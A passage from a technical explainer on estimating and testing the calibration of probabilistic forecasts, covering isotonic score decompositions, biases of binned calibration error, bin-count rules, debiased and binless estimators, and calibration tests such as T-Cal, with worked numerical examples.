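| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 40% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the outcome at 40% is lower than the outcome at 30%, so the algorithm pools the two cases and gets an average of 1/2. This is higher than the 0 at 60%, so that case joins the pool and the average falls to 1/3. The algorithm then stops because the values never decrease.

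The split then needs only three average scores: one for the original forecasts (0.187 here), one for the pooled values (0.111) and one for the base rate (0.25). The calibration term is the original score minus the pooled score, 0.076. The resolution is the base-rate score minus the pooled score, 0.139, and the uncertainty is the base-rate score. With six cases these estimates are mostly noise, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually get a positive calibration term.

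The same calculation works for any proper rule. Under each one, no other non-decreasing values would give a lower average score on the same data, so neither the calibration term nor the resolution can be negative. With squared error, the result matches Murphy's whenever the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts, as they do in the 100-day example. If the frequency really falls over some range of forecasts, the algorithm pools the forecasts in that range and understates the resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues regard such falls as artefacts, which seems reasonable for most forecasters.

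They applied the method to forecasts of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, on 86 days in 2016.

| Forecasting method | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.266 |
| Reference forecast from past rainfall frequencies | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.234 |
| Statistical model (logistic) | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.206 |

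The European model, described as world-leading, scored worse than the base rate. But it had more resolution than the reference forecast, so its main problem was calibration, which is comparatively easy to correct. The statistical model did best on both calibration and resolution, though 86 days is a short record.

### When recalibration destroys information

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) used the isotonic split to re-examine a result of Gupta and Ramdas. They had recalibrated image classifiers by histogram binning, which replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. Doing this separately for each class, without rescaling the results to add up to 1, gave the lowest class-wise calibration error of the methods they compared. They did not report proper scores or accuracy.

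Resin took the predictions of seven classifiers from the original study on two datasets, one with ten kinds of object and the other with a hundred. He compared histogram binning, isotonic regression, and a smoothed version of isotonic regression that connects the pooled values with straight lines so that different forecasts stay different. He tested each method with and without rescaling. The table shows the score and its parts, averaged over classes and classifiers and multiplied by 100.

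| Dataset and method | Calibration | Resolution | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, original forecasts | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| 10 classes, binning without rescaling | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| 10 classes, smoothed isotonic with rescaling | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |
| 100 classes, original forecasts | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| 100 classes, binning without rescaling | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
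| 100 classes, smoothed isotonic with rescaling | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Binning reduced the calibration term by more than 80% on both datasets, but it more than doubled the squared error and the number of misclassified images, because all the images in a bin receive the same forecast. If a bin held the 5% of images with the highest forecasts for one of a hundred equally common classes, at most a fifth of them could belong to that class, so the new forecast could be no higher than 20%, even for images that the classifier had identified with near certainty. Smoothed isotonic regression with rescaling improved calibration less, but it preserved the resolution and had the lowest squared error on both datasets.

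Binning worsens both the squared error and the accuracy, and neither depends on how one estimates the parts. An isotonic estimate of the parts might favour isotonic recalibration, and Resin plans to study possible biases. The gain in calibration also depends on checking each class separately. When Resin rescaled the estimated class frequencies to add up to 1, to approximate full-vector calibration, the calibration term for binning on the ten-class dataset was 0.604, about ten times that of the original forecasts.

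## Estimating calibration error by grouping forecasts

The true calibration error depends on the frequency eta(s), which nobody can observe, so researchers usually estimate the error by grouping similar forecasts into bins. This estimate is called the binned calibration error, and most machine-learning papers report it as ECE.

### The calculation

Divide the range from 0 to 100% into bins and sort the forecasts into them. For each bin, compute the average forecast, the observed frequency of the event, and the gap between the two, ignoring its sign. The binned calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

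binned calibration error = sum over bins of (m/n) × |average forecast − observed frequency|,

where m is the number of forecasts in the bin and n is the total. The table applies this to 100 invented forecasts.

| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Events | Observed frequency | Gap (points) | Gap × share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 20 | 10% | 3 | 15% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 20–40% | 10 | 30% | 4 | 40% | 10 | 1.0 |
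| 40–60% | 10 | 52% | 5 | 50% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 60–80% | 20 | 71% | 13 | 65% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 80–100% | 40 | 93% | 34 | 85% | 8 | 3.2 |

The last column adds up to 6.6 percentage points, so the binned calibration error is 0.066.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out two sources of error in this estimate. Sampling error in the bin averages makes it too high on average. Forecasts that are too high can also offset others in the same bin that are too low, which makes the estimate too low.

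### Sampling noise pushes the estimate up

Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds m independent cases, all with forecast p. The true gap is zero. The observed frequency has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m), and it is roughly normal unless m is small. A normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations away from its mean, so

expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m).

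Each bin's gap is an absolute value, so a frequency that is too high in one bin can't cancel one that is too low in another, and all the chance deviations add to the total. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the average forecasts in the table would have an expected binned calibration error of about 6.3 points. The measured 6.6 points are therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

If each bin holds the same number of forecasts and p is 0.5, where the noise is greatest, 200 forecasts in 15 bins give an expected error of about 0.11. With 10,000 forecasts in 10 bins, it is about 0.013. Using 100 bins for the same 10,000 forecasts raises it to 0.04, because the noise depends on the number of forecasts per bin.

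Some papers average the squared gaps instead. The expected squared gap in a bin is exactly p(1 − p)/m, and the bin's weight is m/n, so each bin adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected total, however many cases it holds. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate that if a calibrated forecaster's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and grouped into K equally wide bins, the expected squared error is almost exactly K/(6n), since p(1 − p) averages 1/6. They also prove that this kind of bias is at most K/n for any set of forecasts.

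Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) showed the problem by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They took the distribution of confidences from ResNet-110, an older image classifier, and generated outcomes that made the simulated model perfectly calibrated. They then drew 200 cases, computed the binned error with 15 equally wide bins, and repeated this a million times. The estimates were systematically well above the true value of zero.

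The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. If the gap is much larger than the noise, chance deviations increase the measured gap about as often as they decrease it, so they average out. The table shows this for a bin of 100 cases where the event's true frequency is 50%.

| True gap (points) | Expected measured gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 20.0 |

The estimate hardly distinguishes a perfect forecaster from one who is off by two points. It also understates improvements. If recalibration reduces the true gap from 5 points to 0, the expected measured gap falls only from 5.8 to 4.0. Gruber and Buettner, in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, derive the same pattern from an approximation to the bias. They found that the measured benefit of recalibrating image classifiers depended heavily on test set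 size, and that common estimators could overstate or understate the true benefit.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) provides an example from the other end of the table, where the calibration error is large. It measured the binned error of the language model DeepSeek-8B on WinoBias, a gender-bias test with 771 questions, by repeatedly drawing subsets of different sizes. The average estimate was 0.263 with 50 questions and 0.240 with 500, so the bias was small compared with the error. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 is too low for a fresh sample of 500 questions, because any two subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 share many questions. Correcting for this overlap gives about 0.013.

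Bias matters most when people use the estimate to choose between well-calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues tested which of three recalibration methods (temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning) each estimator would select for ten image classifiers. The standard estimate selected the best method for three of the ten models. Their proposed alternative, described below, did so for seven, including the same three. Neither selected the best method for the two models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

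The true errors in this test were unknown, so Roelofs and colleagues calculated them from smooth curves fitted to the data. All of these curves rise with the forecast, as their own estimator assumes, so the comparison may favour that estimator somewhat.

### Averaging within bins pushes it down

With unlimited data there would be no sampling noise, but the binned error could still be wrong. In each bin it would equal the absolute value of the average of s − eta(s), whereas the true calibration error uses the average of the absolute value. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function. The absolute value is convex, so in every bin

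|average of (s − eta(s))| ≤ average of |s − eta(s)|.

If we weight both sides by the share of forecasts in each bin and sum over the bins, we find that the population value of the binned error can't exceed the true calibration error. The same proof works for squared gaps, and it also shows that splitting bins can't lower the population value.

The two sides are equal if no bin contains both forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high. For the four-value forecaster from the first section, the forecast of 10% is too low, 40% is right, and 70% and 90% are too high. The true calibration error is nine points. Two bins divided at 50% also give nine points, because they separate the forecast that is too low from the two that are too high. Coarse bins can therefore measure simple overconfidence quite well, although a single bin gives only three points here.

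Kumar and colleagues show that binning can miss large calibration errors when errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 49% and 51%, with one bin below 50% and another above it. The average forecast in the upper bin is 50.5%. If the event always happens when the forecast is between 50% and 50.505%, and never when it is higher, then it happens in 50.5% of the cases in that bin, which matches the average forecast. The lower bin works the same way, with the event happening only for forecasts up to 49.495%. The binned error is zero, but eta(s) is 0 or 1 for every forecast, so the true calibration error is at least 0.49. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a distribution exists for any choice of bins.

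Real models are unlikely to behave like this, though no estimator can rule it out without assumptions about eta. Milder versions also cause errors. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) tested the binned estimate on four invented calibration functions. On three, it did very well compared with methods that come with guarantees. On the fourth, its error stayed large however many cases they added.

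Kumar and colleagues used VGG16, an image classifier that was right on 64.3% of ImageNet's test photographs, to see how much calibration error binning hides in practice. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the outcomes, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 further photographs. With 15 bins, the root of the average squared gap was about 0.02. After increasing the number of bins, they concluded that the real error was at least twice as large.

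Finer bins also add noise, so a rising estimate doesn't by itself prove that coarse bins were hiding errors. But with 100 bins, noise would add at most 0.25 × 100/25,000 = 0.001 to the expected squared error, while a rise in the error from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.0012 to its square. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise unless there were many more bins. The absolute version of the error also rose on ImageNet, but the results were inconclusive on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images of ten kinds of object.

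VGG16 and ResNet-110 are old models, and these experiments are evidence about the estimators. They don't show how well calibrated current models are.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, combine the two biases. The expected estimate is no lower than the population value for the same bins, and that population value is no higher than the true error. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average.

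### How many bins to use

Using more bins conceals less miscalibration but makes the estimate noisier. Futami and Fujisawa balance these two errors by assuming that eta(s) never changes more than L times as fast as s. With B equally wide bins, the error from concealment is then at most (1 + L)/B, and the error from sampling noise is at most about 1.18 × √(B/n). The sum of these bounds is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. That minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it requires eight times as much data.

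The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With L = 1 and 10,000 forecasts, the best choice is about 49 bins, and the bound on the average distance between the estimate and the true calibration error is still 12 percentage points. The estimate is usually much closer than that, because the bound covers the worst case. Futami and Fujisawa add that binning doesn't converge faster when the calibration function is smoother, so the slow rate is a limitation of the method.

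Researchers use many rules to choose the number of bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, uses Sturges' rule, which sets the number of bins to log₂(n) + 1, rounded up, where n is the number of forecasts. Chatterjee and Barber compared four others. The table shows the number of bins, K, that each rule gives and the noise for a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread forecasts, calculated as √(K/(6n)).

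| Rule | Bins for 1,000 forecasts | Noise | Bins for 10,000 forecasts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.041 | 10 | 0.013 |
| Sturges | 11 | 0.043 | 15 | 0.016 |
| Cube root of n | 10 | 0.041 | 22 | 0.019 |
| Square root of n | 32 | 0.073 | 100 | 0.041 |
| n/20 | 50 | 0.091 | 500 | 0.091 |

The n/20 rule always puts about 20 cases in each bin, so the noise in each bin does not fall as the sample grows. In Chatterjee and Barber's simulations, its estimate was too high at every sample size. Using ten bins missed most of the miscalibration when eta rose and fell many times. The square-root and cube-root rules eventually gave good estimates, but they needed far more data when eta was complicated.

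The number of bins hardly matters for badly calibrated models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration of LLaMA-3, an open language model, on questions in languages other than English. The model's binned error stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% as the number of bins increased from 10 to 25.

The choice of bins matters more when forecasts cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most stated confidences were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. The binned error differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because small changes in the boundaries moved many cases from one bin to another. A simple alternative is to give each common value its own group, which avoids averaging over different forecasts.

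Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation. They show that computing the binned error amounts to fitting a curve to the test data, assuming that the calibration gap is constant within each bin. As with any other fitted curve, one can therefore fit it to part of the data with different numbers of bins and keep the number that best predicts the outcomes in the rest.

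They tested this on five million artificial images, enough to determine the true calibration functions almost exactly. With 10,000 cases, the fitted curve was on average 0.59 points from the true one, compared with 0.66 points for 15 bins holding equal numbers of cases. A continuous curve made of straight segments was closer, at 0.46 points. With 1,000 cases, the distances were 1.15, 1.33 and 0.80 points respectively. A more accurate curve doesn't always give a better estimate of the total error, because mistakes in different parts of the curve can cancel out.

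### Equally full bins

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of forecasts. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers consistently gave less biased estimates on data simulated from ten image classifiers.

The formula for squared gaps helps to explain this. Every bin that isn't empty adds p(1 − p)/n to the noise, even if it holds only a few cases. For 15 equally wide bins from 0 to 100%, these terms add up to 2.5/n. But a confident image classifier makes most of its forecasts close to 100%, so if its forecasts are split into 15 equally full bins, perhaps 14 will have an average forecast near 99% and one near 60%. Since p(1 − p) is only about 0.01 at 99%, the total is 0.38/n. Equally full bins are also narrow where forecasts are common, so they hide less miscalibration there.

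The advantage is smaller when forecasts are more evenly spread, as Roelofs and colleagues found for the ImageNet models. Forecasts that cluster on a few values are also hard to divide into groups of equal size, because cases with the same forecast should stay together.

### Subtracting the noise

For squared gaps, one can estimate the noise and remove it. If f is the observed frequency in a bin of m cases, f(1 − f)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the variance of f. The debiased estimator subtracts this from each squared gap before averaging:

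sum over bins of (m/n) × [(average forecast − f)² − f(1 − f)/(m − 1)].

Meteorologists introduced this correction in 2012. For the 100 forecasts in the first table, the average squared gap is 0.0048 and the estimated noise is 0.0105, so the corrected value is −0.0057. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate is negative here because the gaps were smaller than chance alone would typically produce. If 1,000 forecasts had given the same frequencies, the estimated noise would be 0.0010 and the corrected value would be 0.0038. Its square root is 0.062, compared with 0.069 without the correction.

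Kumar and colleagues analyze how much data this correction saves for a forecaster that uses B different values, each reasonably often. The uncorrected estimate has a bias of order B/n, because every value adds about the same amount of noise. After the correction, the remaining errors vary in sign and partly cancel, so their sum is only of order √B/n. The number of cases needed to estimate the squared calibration error to within half of its value is proportional to B without the correction and to √B with it, a tenfold difference when B is 100.

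The correction can change which model people choose. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues looked for the most accurate forecasts with a calibration error below 1.5%. They used the corrected estimate to show that a model with 100 different forecast values met this limit. With the uncorrected one, they could justify only 15 values, which made the model's squared error 13% higher.

Absolute gaps have no equally simple formula. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding simulated noise to the observed frequencies, measuring how much the binned error rises on average, and subtracting that amount from the original estimate. The method worked well in their experiments, but they describe it as a heuristic.

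Neither correction helps with errors that cancel within a bin, so a debiased estimate for the forecasts between 49% and 51% would still be close to zero.

### Adding bins until the frequencies stop rising

Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins with a rule they call the monotonic sweep. It divides the forecasts into equally full bins, starting with two and adding one at a time until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next. It then goes back to the previous number of bins. Like isotonic regression, the rule assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises, so it treats a fall as noise and a sign that the bins have become too small.

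On data simulated from the ten image classifiers, the average size of the bias was 31% lower with this rule than with the debiased estimator, when both used bins with equal numbers of forecasts. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was better. The better choice therefore depends partly on how well calibrated one expects the model to be. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its measurements of language models.

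The rule can fail when forecasts contain little information. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, but the event happens half the time whatever the forecast. The true calibration error is 15 points. With two bins, the observed frequencies differ only by chance, so about half the time the bin with higher forecasts has the lower frequency and the rule goes back to a single bin. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both about 50%, so the estimated error is close to zero. This can happen even though the calibration function is flat and so satisfies the assumption that it never falls. The image classifiers in the simulations were much more informative, so this problem didn't arise.

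Better estimators also can't make up for a shortage of data. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues checked how often an estimate could distinguish a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one. Even with the sweep, they needed more than 10,000 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors larger than 10%.

### Estimates without bins

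Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins by comparing neighbours. They sort the cases by forecast, compute y − s for each one, multiply each value by the next, and average the products. Suppose two neighbours both have a forecast of 70%. The product is 0.09 if both events happen, −0.21 if only one does, and 0.49 if neither does. If the true frequency is 70%, the expected product is

0.49 × 0.09 − 0.42 × 0.21 + 0.09 × 0.49 = 0.

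If two independent cases both have a forecast of 70% and the true frequency is 50%, the expected product of their forecast errors is 0.25 × 0.09 − 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.04, the square of the 20-point gap. Noise doesn't inflate the estimate, because the product of the two cases' chance errors averages zero. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error and is close to it unless eta fluctuates wildly.

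In tests on simulated data and on four models that classify product reviews, the neighbour method was closer to the true value than the binned estimates when averaged over 100 repetitions. A single neighbour estimate can still be far off. For a calibrated forecaster with 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, its standard deviation is about 0.006, which equals the squared error of a forecaster who is off by nearly eight percentage points. The debiased estimator with ten bins has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so it is probably the better choice when the calibration function is smooth and the sample is modest.

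Another approach uses half of the data to determine whether the forecasts in a bin are too high or too low, and the other half to measure the gap in that direction. The usual method takes the absolute gap, which multiplies the signed gap by whichever of +1 or −1 makes it positive. Because the same outcomes determine both the sign and the size, noise always adds to the total. With separate halves, the expected result is zero if the true gap is zero. If the first half gives the wrong direction, the measured gap will tend to be negative, so the estimate can be too low on average but not too high.

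In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply this idea without bins. They fit a flexible recalibration curve to part of the data and use it to decide whether each remaining forecast is too high or too low. On test problems with known calibration errors, their estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for yes-or-no outcomes. They also prove that no estimator can be unbiased in general, even in a very simple setting.

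Gruber and Buettner show that a proper score can measure how much recalibration has improved calibration, though not how much calibration error remains. If recalibration never gives two different forecasts the same new value, it leaves the resolution unchanged, so any change in the average score comes from the calibration term. The average score on a test set is unbiased and needs no bins. In their experiments, this was the only method whose estimate of the improvement didn't depend strongly on the size of the test set.

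### Forecasters that use only a few values

If a forecaster uses only a few values, we don't need to pool different forecasts, and each observed frequency is an unbiased estimate of eta(s). Histogram binning, the recalibration method that Resin tested, can turn any model into such a forecaster. But it needs a lot of data, because it estimates a separate frequency for every bin from outcomes of 0 and 1.

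Kumar and colleagues propose a method called scaling-binning, which divides the recalibration data into three parts:

1. Fit a smooth curve, such as the S-shaped curve of Platt scaling, to the first part.
2. Use the second part to choose bins that contain equal numbers of the fitted values.
3. In each bin, replace every forecast with the average fitted value from the third part.

The last step needs few cases because the fitted values in a bin are close together. In a bin from 60% to 65%, they differ by at most five points, whereas the outcomes can differ by 100.

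The table compares the amounts of data that Kumar and colleagues derive for B forecast values and a calibration error of ε. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the numbers only indicate relative sizes.

| Task | Method | Cases needed | With B = 100 and ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the error to about ε | Histogram binning | B/ε² | 250,000 |
| Reduce the error to about ε | Scaling-binning | 1/ε² + B | 2,600 |
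| Estimate an error of size ε | Uncorrected squared gaps | B/ε² | 250,000 |
| Estimate an error of size ε | Debiased squared gaps | √B/ε² | 25,000 |

Scaling-binning gave a calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning when both were used to recalibrate a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 images and 100 bins per class. On ImageNet, its error for the top prediction was five times lower. The method depends on the smooth curve being a reasonably good fit. If no curve of the chosen shape is close to the true calibration function, more data won't remove the remaining error, though one can still measure it.

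The measured error applies only to the new, coarser forecasts. Ciosek and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. If bins are used only to measure the original model's calibration, the result depends on the choice of bins. Making the bins part of the model allows its calibration to be measured properly, but is likely to make its forecasts worse, as it did in Resin's experiments. Kumar and colleagues prove that forecasts get only slightly worse when there are many bins, but checking the calibration of more bins requires more data.

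## What tests and error bounds can establish from finite data

A reported calibration error of 2% may come from a perfectly calibrated forecaster who had bad luck, or from a worse one whose errors cancelled within bins. One can test whether a perfectly calibrated forecaster could plausibly have produced the record, or calculate a limit that the true calibration error is unlikely to exceed. The calculations below assume independent outcomes; a later section covers dependent ones.

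### One forecast value

Suppose a forecaster says 99% every time, but the event really happens 98% of the time. In 800 cases, we would expect 8 failures from a calibrated forecaster, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and 16 from this one, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If we raise the alarm at more than 12.6 failures, which is 8 plus 1.645 standard deviations, we wrongly accuse a calibrated forecaster about 5% of the time and catch this one about 80% of the time. In general, for a forecast s and a lower true frequency f, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about

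n = [1.645 × √(s(1 − s)) + 0.842 × √(f(1 − f))]² / (s − f)²

cases.

| Forecast | True frequency | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 800 |
| 90% | 89% | 5,700 |
| 70% | 69% | 13,100 |
| 50% | 49% | 15,500 |
| 50% | 45% | 620 |
| 50% | 40% | 150 |

Detecting the same one-point gap takes about 20 times as many cases at 50% as at 99%, because outcomes vary more at 50% and a drop from 99% to 98% doubles the expected number of failures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier gave the extra cross-entropy of a wrong forecast, also measures the average evidence per case. It is 0.0039 for a forecast of 99% and a true frequency of 98%, but only 0.0002 for 50% and 49%. Telling 99.9% from 99.8% takes about 8,000 cases, again enough to expect 8 failures at the higher frequency and 16 at the lower.

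With a single forecast value, the count of events contains all the relevant information, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one based on this count. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) uses the same coin-tossing problem to show that the number of cases must grow in proportion to 1/gap², whatever the test.

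### What a pass means

With only 200 forecasts of 50%, the test rejects calibration 5% of the time when the forecaster is calibrated and 9% of the time when the true frequency is 49%. Even when the true frequency is 45%, it misses the error more than half the time. A pass on 200 cases is therefore almost no evidence against a one-point error and weak evidence against a five-point one. Lee and colleagues note that passing their own test, T-Cal, means only that there is no statistically significant evidence of miscalibration, although their tables use the word "accept".

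Tests on very large samples have the opposite problem of detecting errors that hardly anyone would care about. With ten million forecasts of 50%, a test would almost certainly detect a true frequency of 49.9%. Lee and colleagues don't expect any model trained on finite data to be perfectly calibrated, and they give a version of their test that tolerates a small enough error.

A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail result from a test. If an event forecast at 50% happened in 100 of 200 cases, the 95% interval for its true frequency runs from 43% to 57%, so the forecasts could still be off by nearly seven points. If 100 forecasts of 99% all came true, the true frequency could still be as low as 97%, since 100 successes in a row would then have about a 5% chance of happening.

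With several forecast values, some intervals may miss the true frequency by chance unless we widen them. Suppose a forecaster uses ten values, 1,000 times each. A single 95% interval around 50% extends 3.1 points in each direction. To have 95% confidence that all ten intervals are right, we can allow each an error rate of 0.5%, which widens this one to 4.4 points in each direction. Together, the ten widened intervals form a confidence band for the calibration function.

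For forecasts that can take any value, we can draw a band for the calibration function if we assume the event never becomes less frequent as the forecast rises. Suppose 1,000 forecasts fall in each of ten bins, and the event happened in 45% of the cases in the 40% to 50% bin and 55% of the cases in the 50% to 60% bin. The true frequency at a forecast of exactly 50% must lie between the average true frequencies in these two bins. With the 4.4-point margins, it lies between 40.6% and 59.4%. The band is wide, but it requires no assumption about how fast the calibration function rises.

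### Why no test works for every continuous curve

Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect all substantial miscalibration, however much data it has, if we assume only that the calibration function is continuous. Suppose a test wrongly flags a perfectly calibrated forecaster with probability at most α. At every sample size, its worst-case probability of missing a continuous calibration function with an error of 0.1 is at least 1 − α. With α at 5%, ignoring the data and flagging forecasters at random 5% of the time would do equally well in the worst case.

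The figure of 0.1 is arbitrary, as Lee and colleagues say. They also add the errors for both outcomes, so their 0.1 corresponds to a true calibration error of 0.05 as defined here. The curves in their proof, however, have an error of nearly nine points.

The proof starts with a calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are evenly spread from 0 to 100%. It then adds waves to the calibration function for forecasts between 25% and 75%:

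eta(s) = s + √(s(1 − s)/3) × sin(2πk(s − 1/4)),

where k is a whole number that determines how narrow the waves are. With k = 10,000, the event happens 79% of the time when the forecast is 50.0025% and 21% of the time when it is 50.0075%. The forecasts are badly wrong almost everywhere in this range, but the errors alternate in sign so quickly that they average out over any interval of ordinary width.

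If we knew k, about 100 cases would usually be enough to detect the waves, because we could compare outcomes at the crests with outcomes at the troughs. The difficulty is that k could be anything. Suppose someone picks one of M such curves at random. For each possible record, let L be its average probability under the M curves divided by its probability under perfect calibration. If the forecaster is calibrated, L has a mean of 1 and a variance of

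((13/12)ⁿ − 1)/M.

A test's average chance of detecting one of the curves exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most the standard deviation of L. For n = 100, (13/12)ⁿ is about 3,000, so with 30 million curves the standard deviation is 0.01. A 5% test would then detect a randomly chosen curve at most 6% of the time. A larger sample requires more curves, but we can use as many as we need.

The theorem rules out a sample size that is sufficient for all continuous calibration functions. For any one of these functions, we would eventually find the calibration error by using narrower bins as the data accumulate. Ciosek and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarize it as saying that, for some continuous calibration functions, every estimate remains wrong by a constant even with infinite data.

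The problem does not arise when forecasts are limited to whole percentages. There are only 101 possible values, and we can estimate the true frequency for a forecast of 50% directly from all the cases that received it. Rounding a wavy forecaster's numbers to whole percentages removes nearly all of the miscalibration, because each rounded value covers many waves. Waves this narrow make almost no difference to someone who only needs to know whether the probability is above some threshold.

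### What a test can detect if the curve is smooth

A guarantee for forecasts that can take any value requires ruling out rapid waves in the gap eta(s) − s. Lee and colleagues do this by assuming that the gap is Hölder smooth. We write r for the degree of smoothness, which they call s, because s is the forecast here. If r = 1, the gap changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the forecast. If r = 2, the same holds for the slope of the gap, so the curve bends only gradually. Values below 1 allow more abrupt changes.

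With smoothness r, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect is proportional to

n^(−2r/(4r + 1)).

| Smoothness r | Smallest detectable error | Data needed to halve it | Bins for 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | proportional to n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much | 464 |
| 1 | proportional to n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as much | 39 |
| 2 | proportional to n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times as much | 7 |

For a single forecast value, halving the detectable gap takes four times as much data. For a curve, it takes more than that, even if the curve is smooth. Lee and colleagues prove that T-Cal achieves this rate and that no test can improve on it. The theory leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't give the number of cases needed for a particular error. Their guarantee of detection assumes that forecasts are spread over the whole range without being very dense or very sparse anywhere. Image classifiers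 that make most of their forecasts close to 100% don't fit this assumption well.

T-Cal uses a debiased average of the squared gaps in bins, similar to the one described earlier. Lee and colleagues show why the correction matters with an example in which the uncorrected average is lower for a miscalibrated forecaster than for a calibrated one. The miscalibrated forecaster's true frequencies are more extreme than the forecasts, so the outcomes vary less, which lowers the average by more than the miscalibration raises it.

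Since r is unknown in practice, T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, up to a number that depends on the sample size. It rejects calibration if any of these tests finds a significant error, and it uses a stricter threshold for each one to limit false alarms. Not knowing r makes the procedure only slightly less sensitive.

The threshold for a calibration test can come from simulation. One keeps the forecasts, redraws each outcome at random using its forecast probability, and computes the same statistic. If this is done 19 times, a calibrated forecaster's real record will give a higher value than all 19 simulated ones at most 5% of the time. This holds without any smoothness assumption, which is needed only to guarantee that the test detects miscalibration.

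On simulated forecasts with a wavy calibration function, T-Cal detected errors that two common methods missed. One, a test with a fixed number of bins, can't detect waves narrower than a bin, however large the sample. The other fits an S-shaped curve to the outcomes and checks whether its slope and position match perfect calibration, so it also misses waves.

Lee and colleagues then tested image classifiers before and after recalibration. For a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, they used 2,000 images for recalibration and 8,000 for testing. The model passed after Platt scaling, with a binned calibration error of 1.84%, but failed after scaling-binning, even though the error was lower, at 1.57%.

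Lee and colleagues conclude that noise can dominate the binned error. With 8,000 cases and 15 bins, noise can add up to 1.7 points to the error of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so neither figure is very informative by itself. The two results also come from different tests. Platt scaling gives continuous forecasts, which they checked with T-Cal. Scaling-binning gives only a few values, so they tested each value separately with an exact binomial test and a stricter threshold. A method can fail that test because of one clearly wrong value, even if its average error is small.

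Failing a test also does not mean that the error is large. On ImageNet, with 40,000 test images, one network failed after histogram binning, with a binned error of 0.46%, but passed after a different recalibration, with a binned error of 0.62%.

### Certifying that the error is small

A company that wants to show that its model is well calibrated needs an upper bound. The task is fairly easy if the forecasts take only K different values. The measured error can then be too low only because the observed frequencies differ from the true ones. By a standard result on averages of independent outcomes, McDiarmid's inequality, we can say with 95% confidence that the average error over the forecasts in the record is at most

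measured error + ½ × √(K/n) + √(ln(20)/(2n)).

With ten forecast values and 10,000 cases, the two added terms total 2.8 percentage points. With forecasts in whole percentages, they total 6.2 points for 10,000 cases and 0.6 points for a million.

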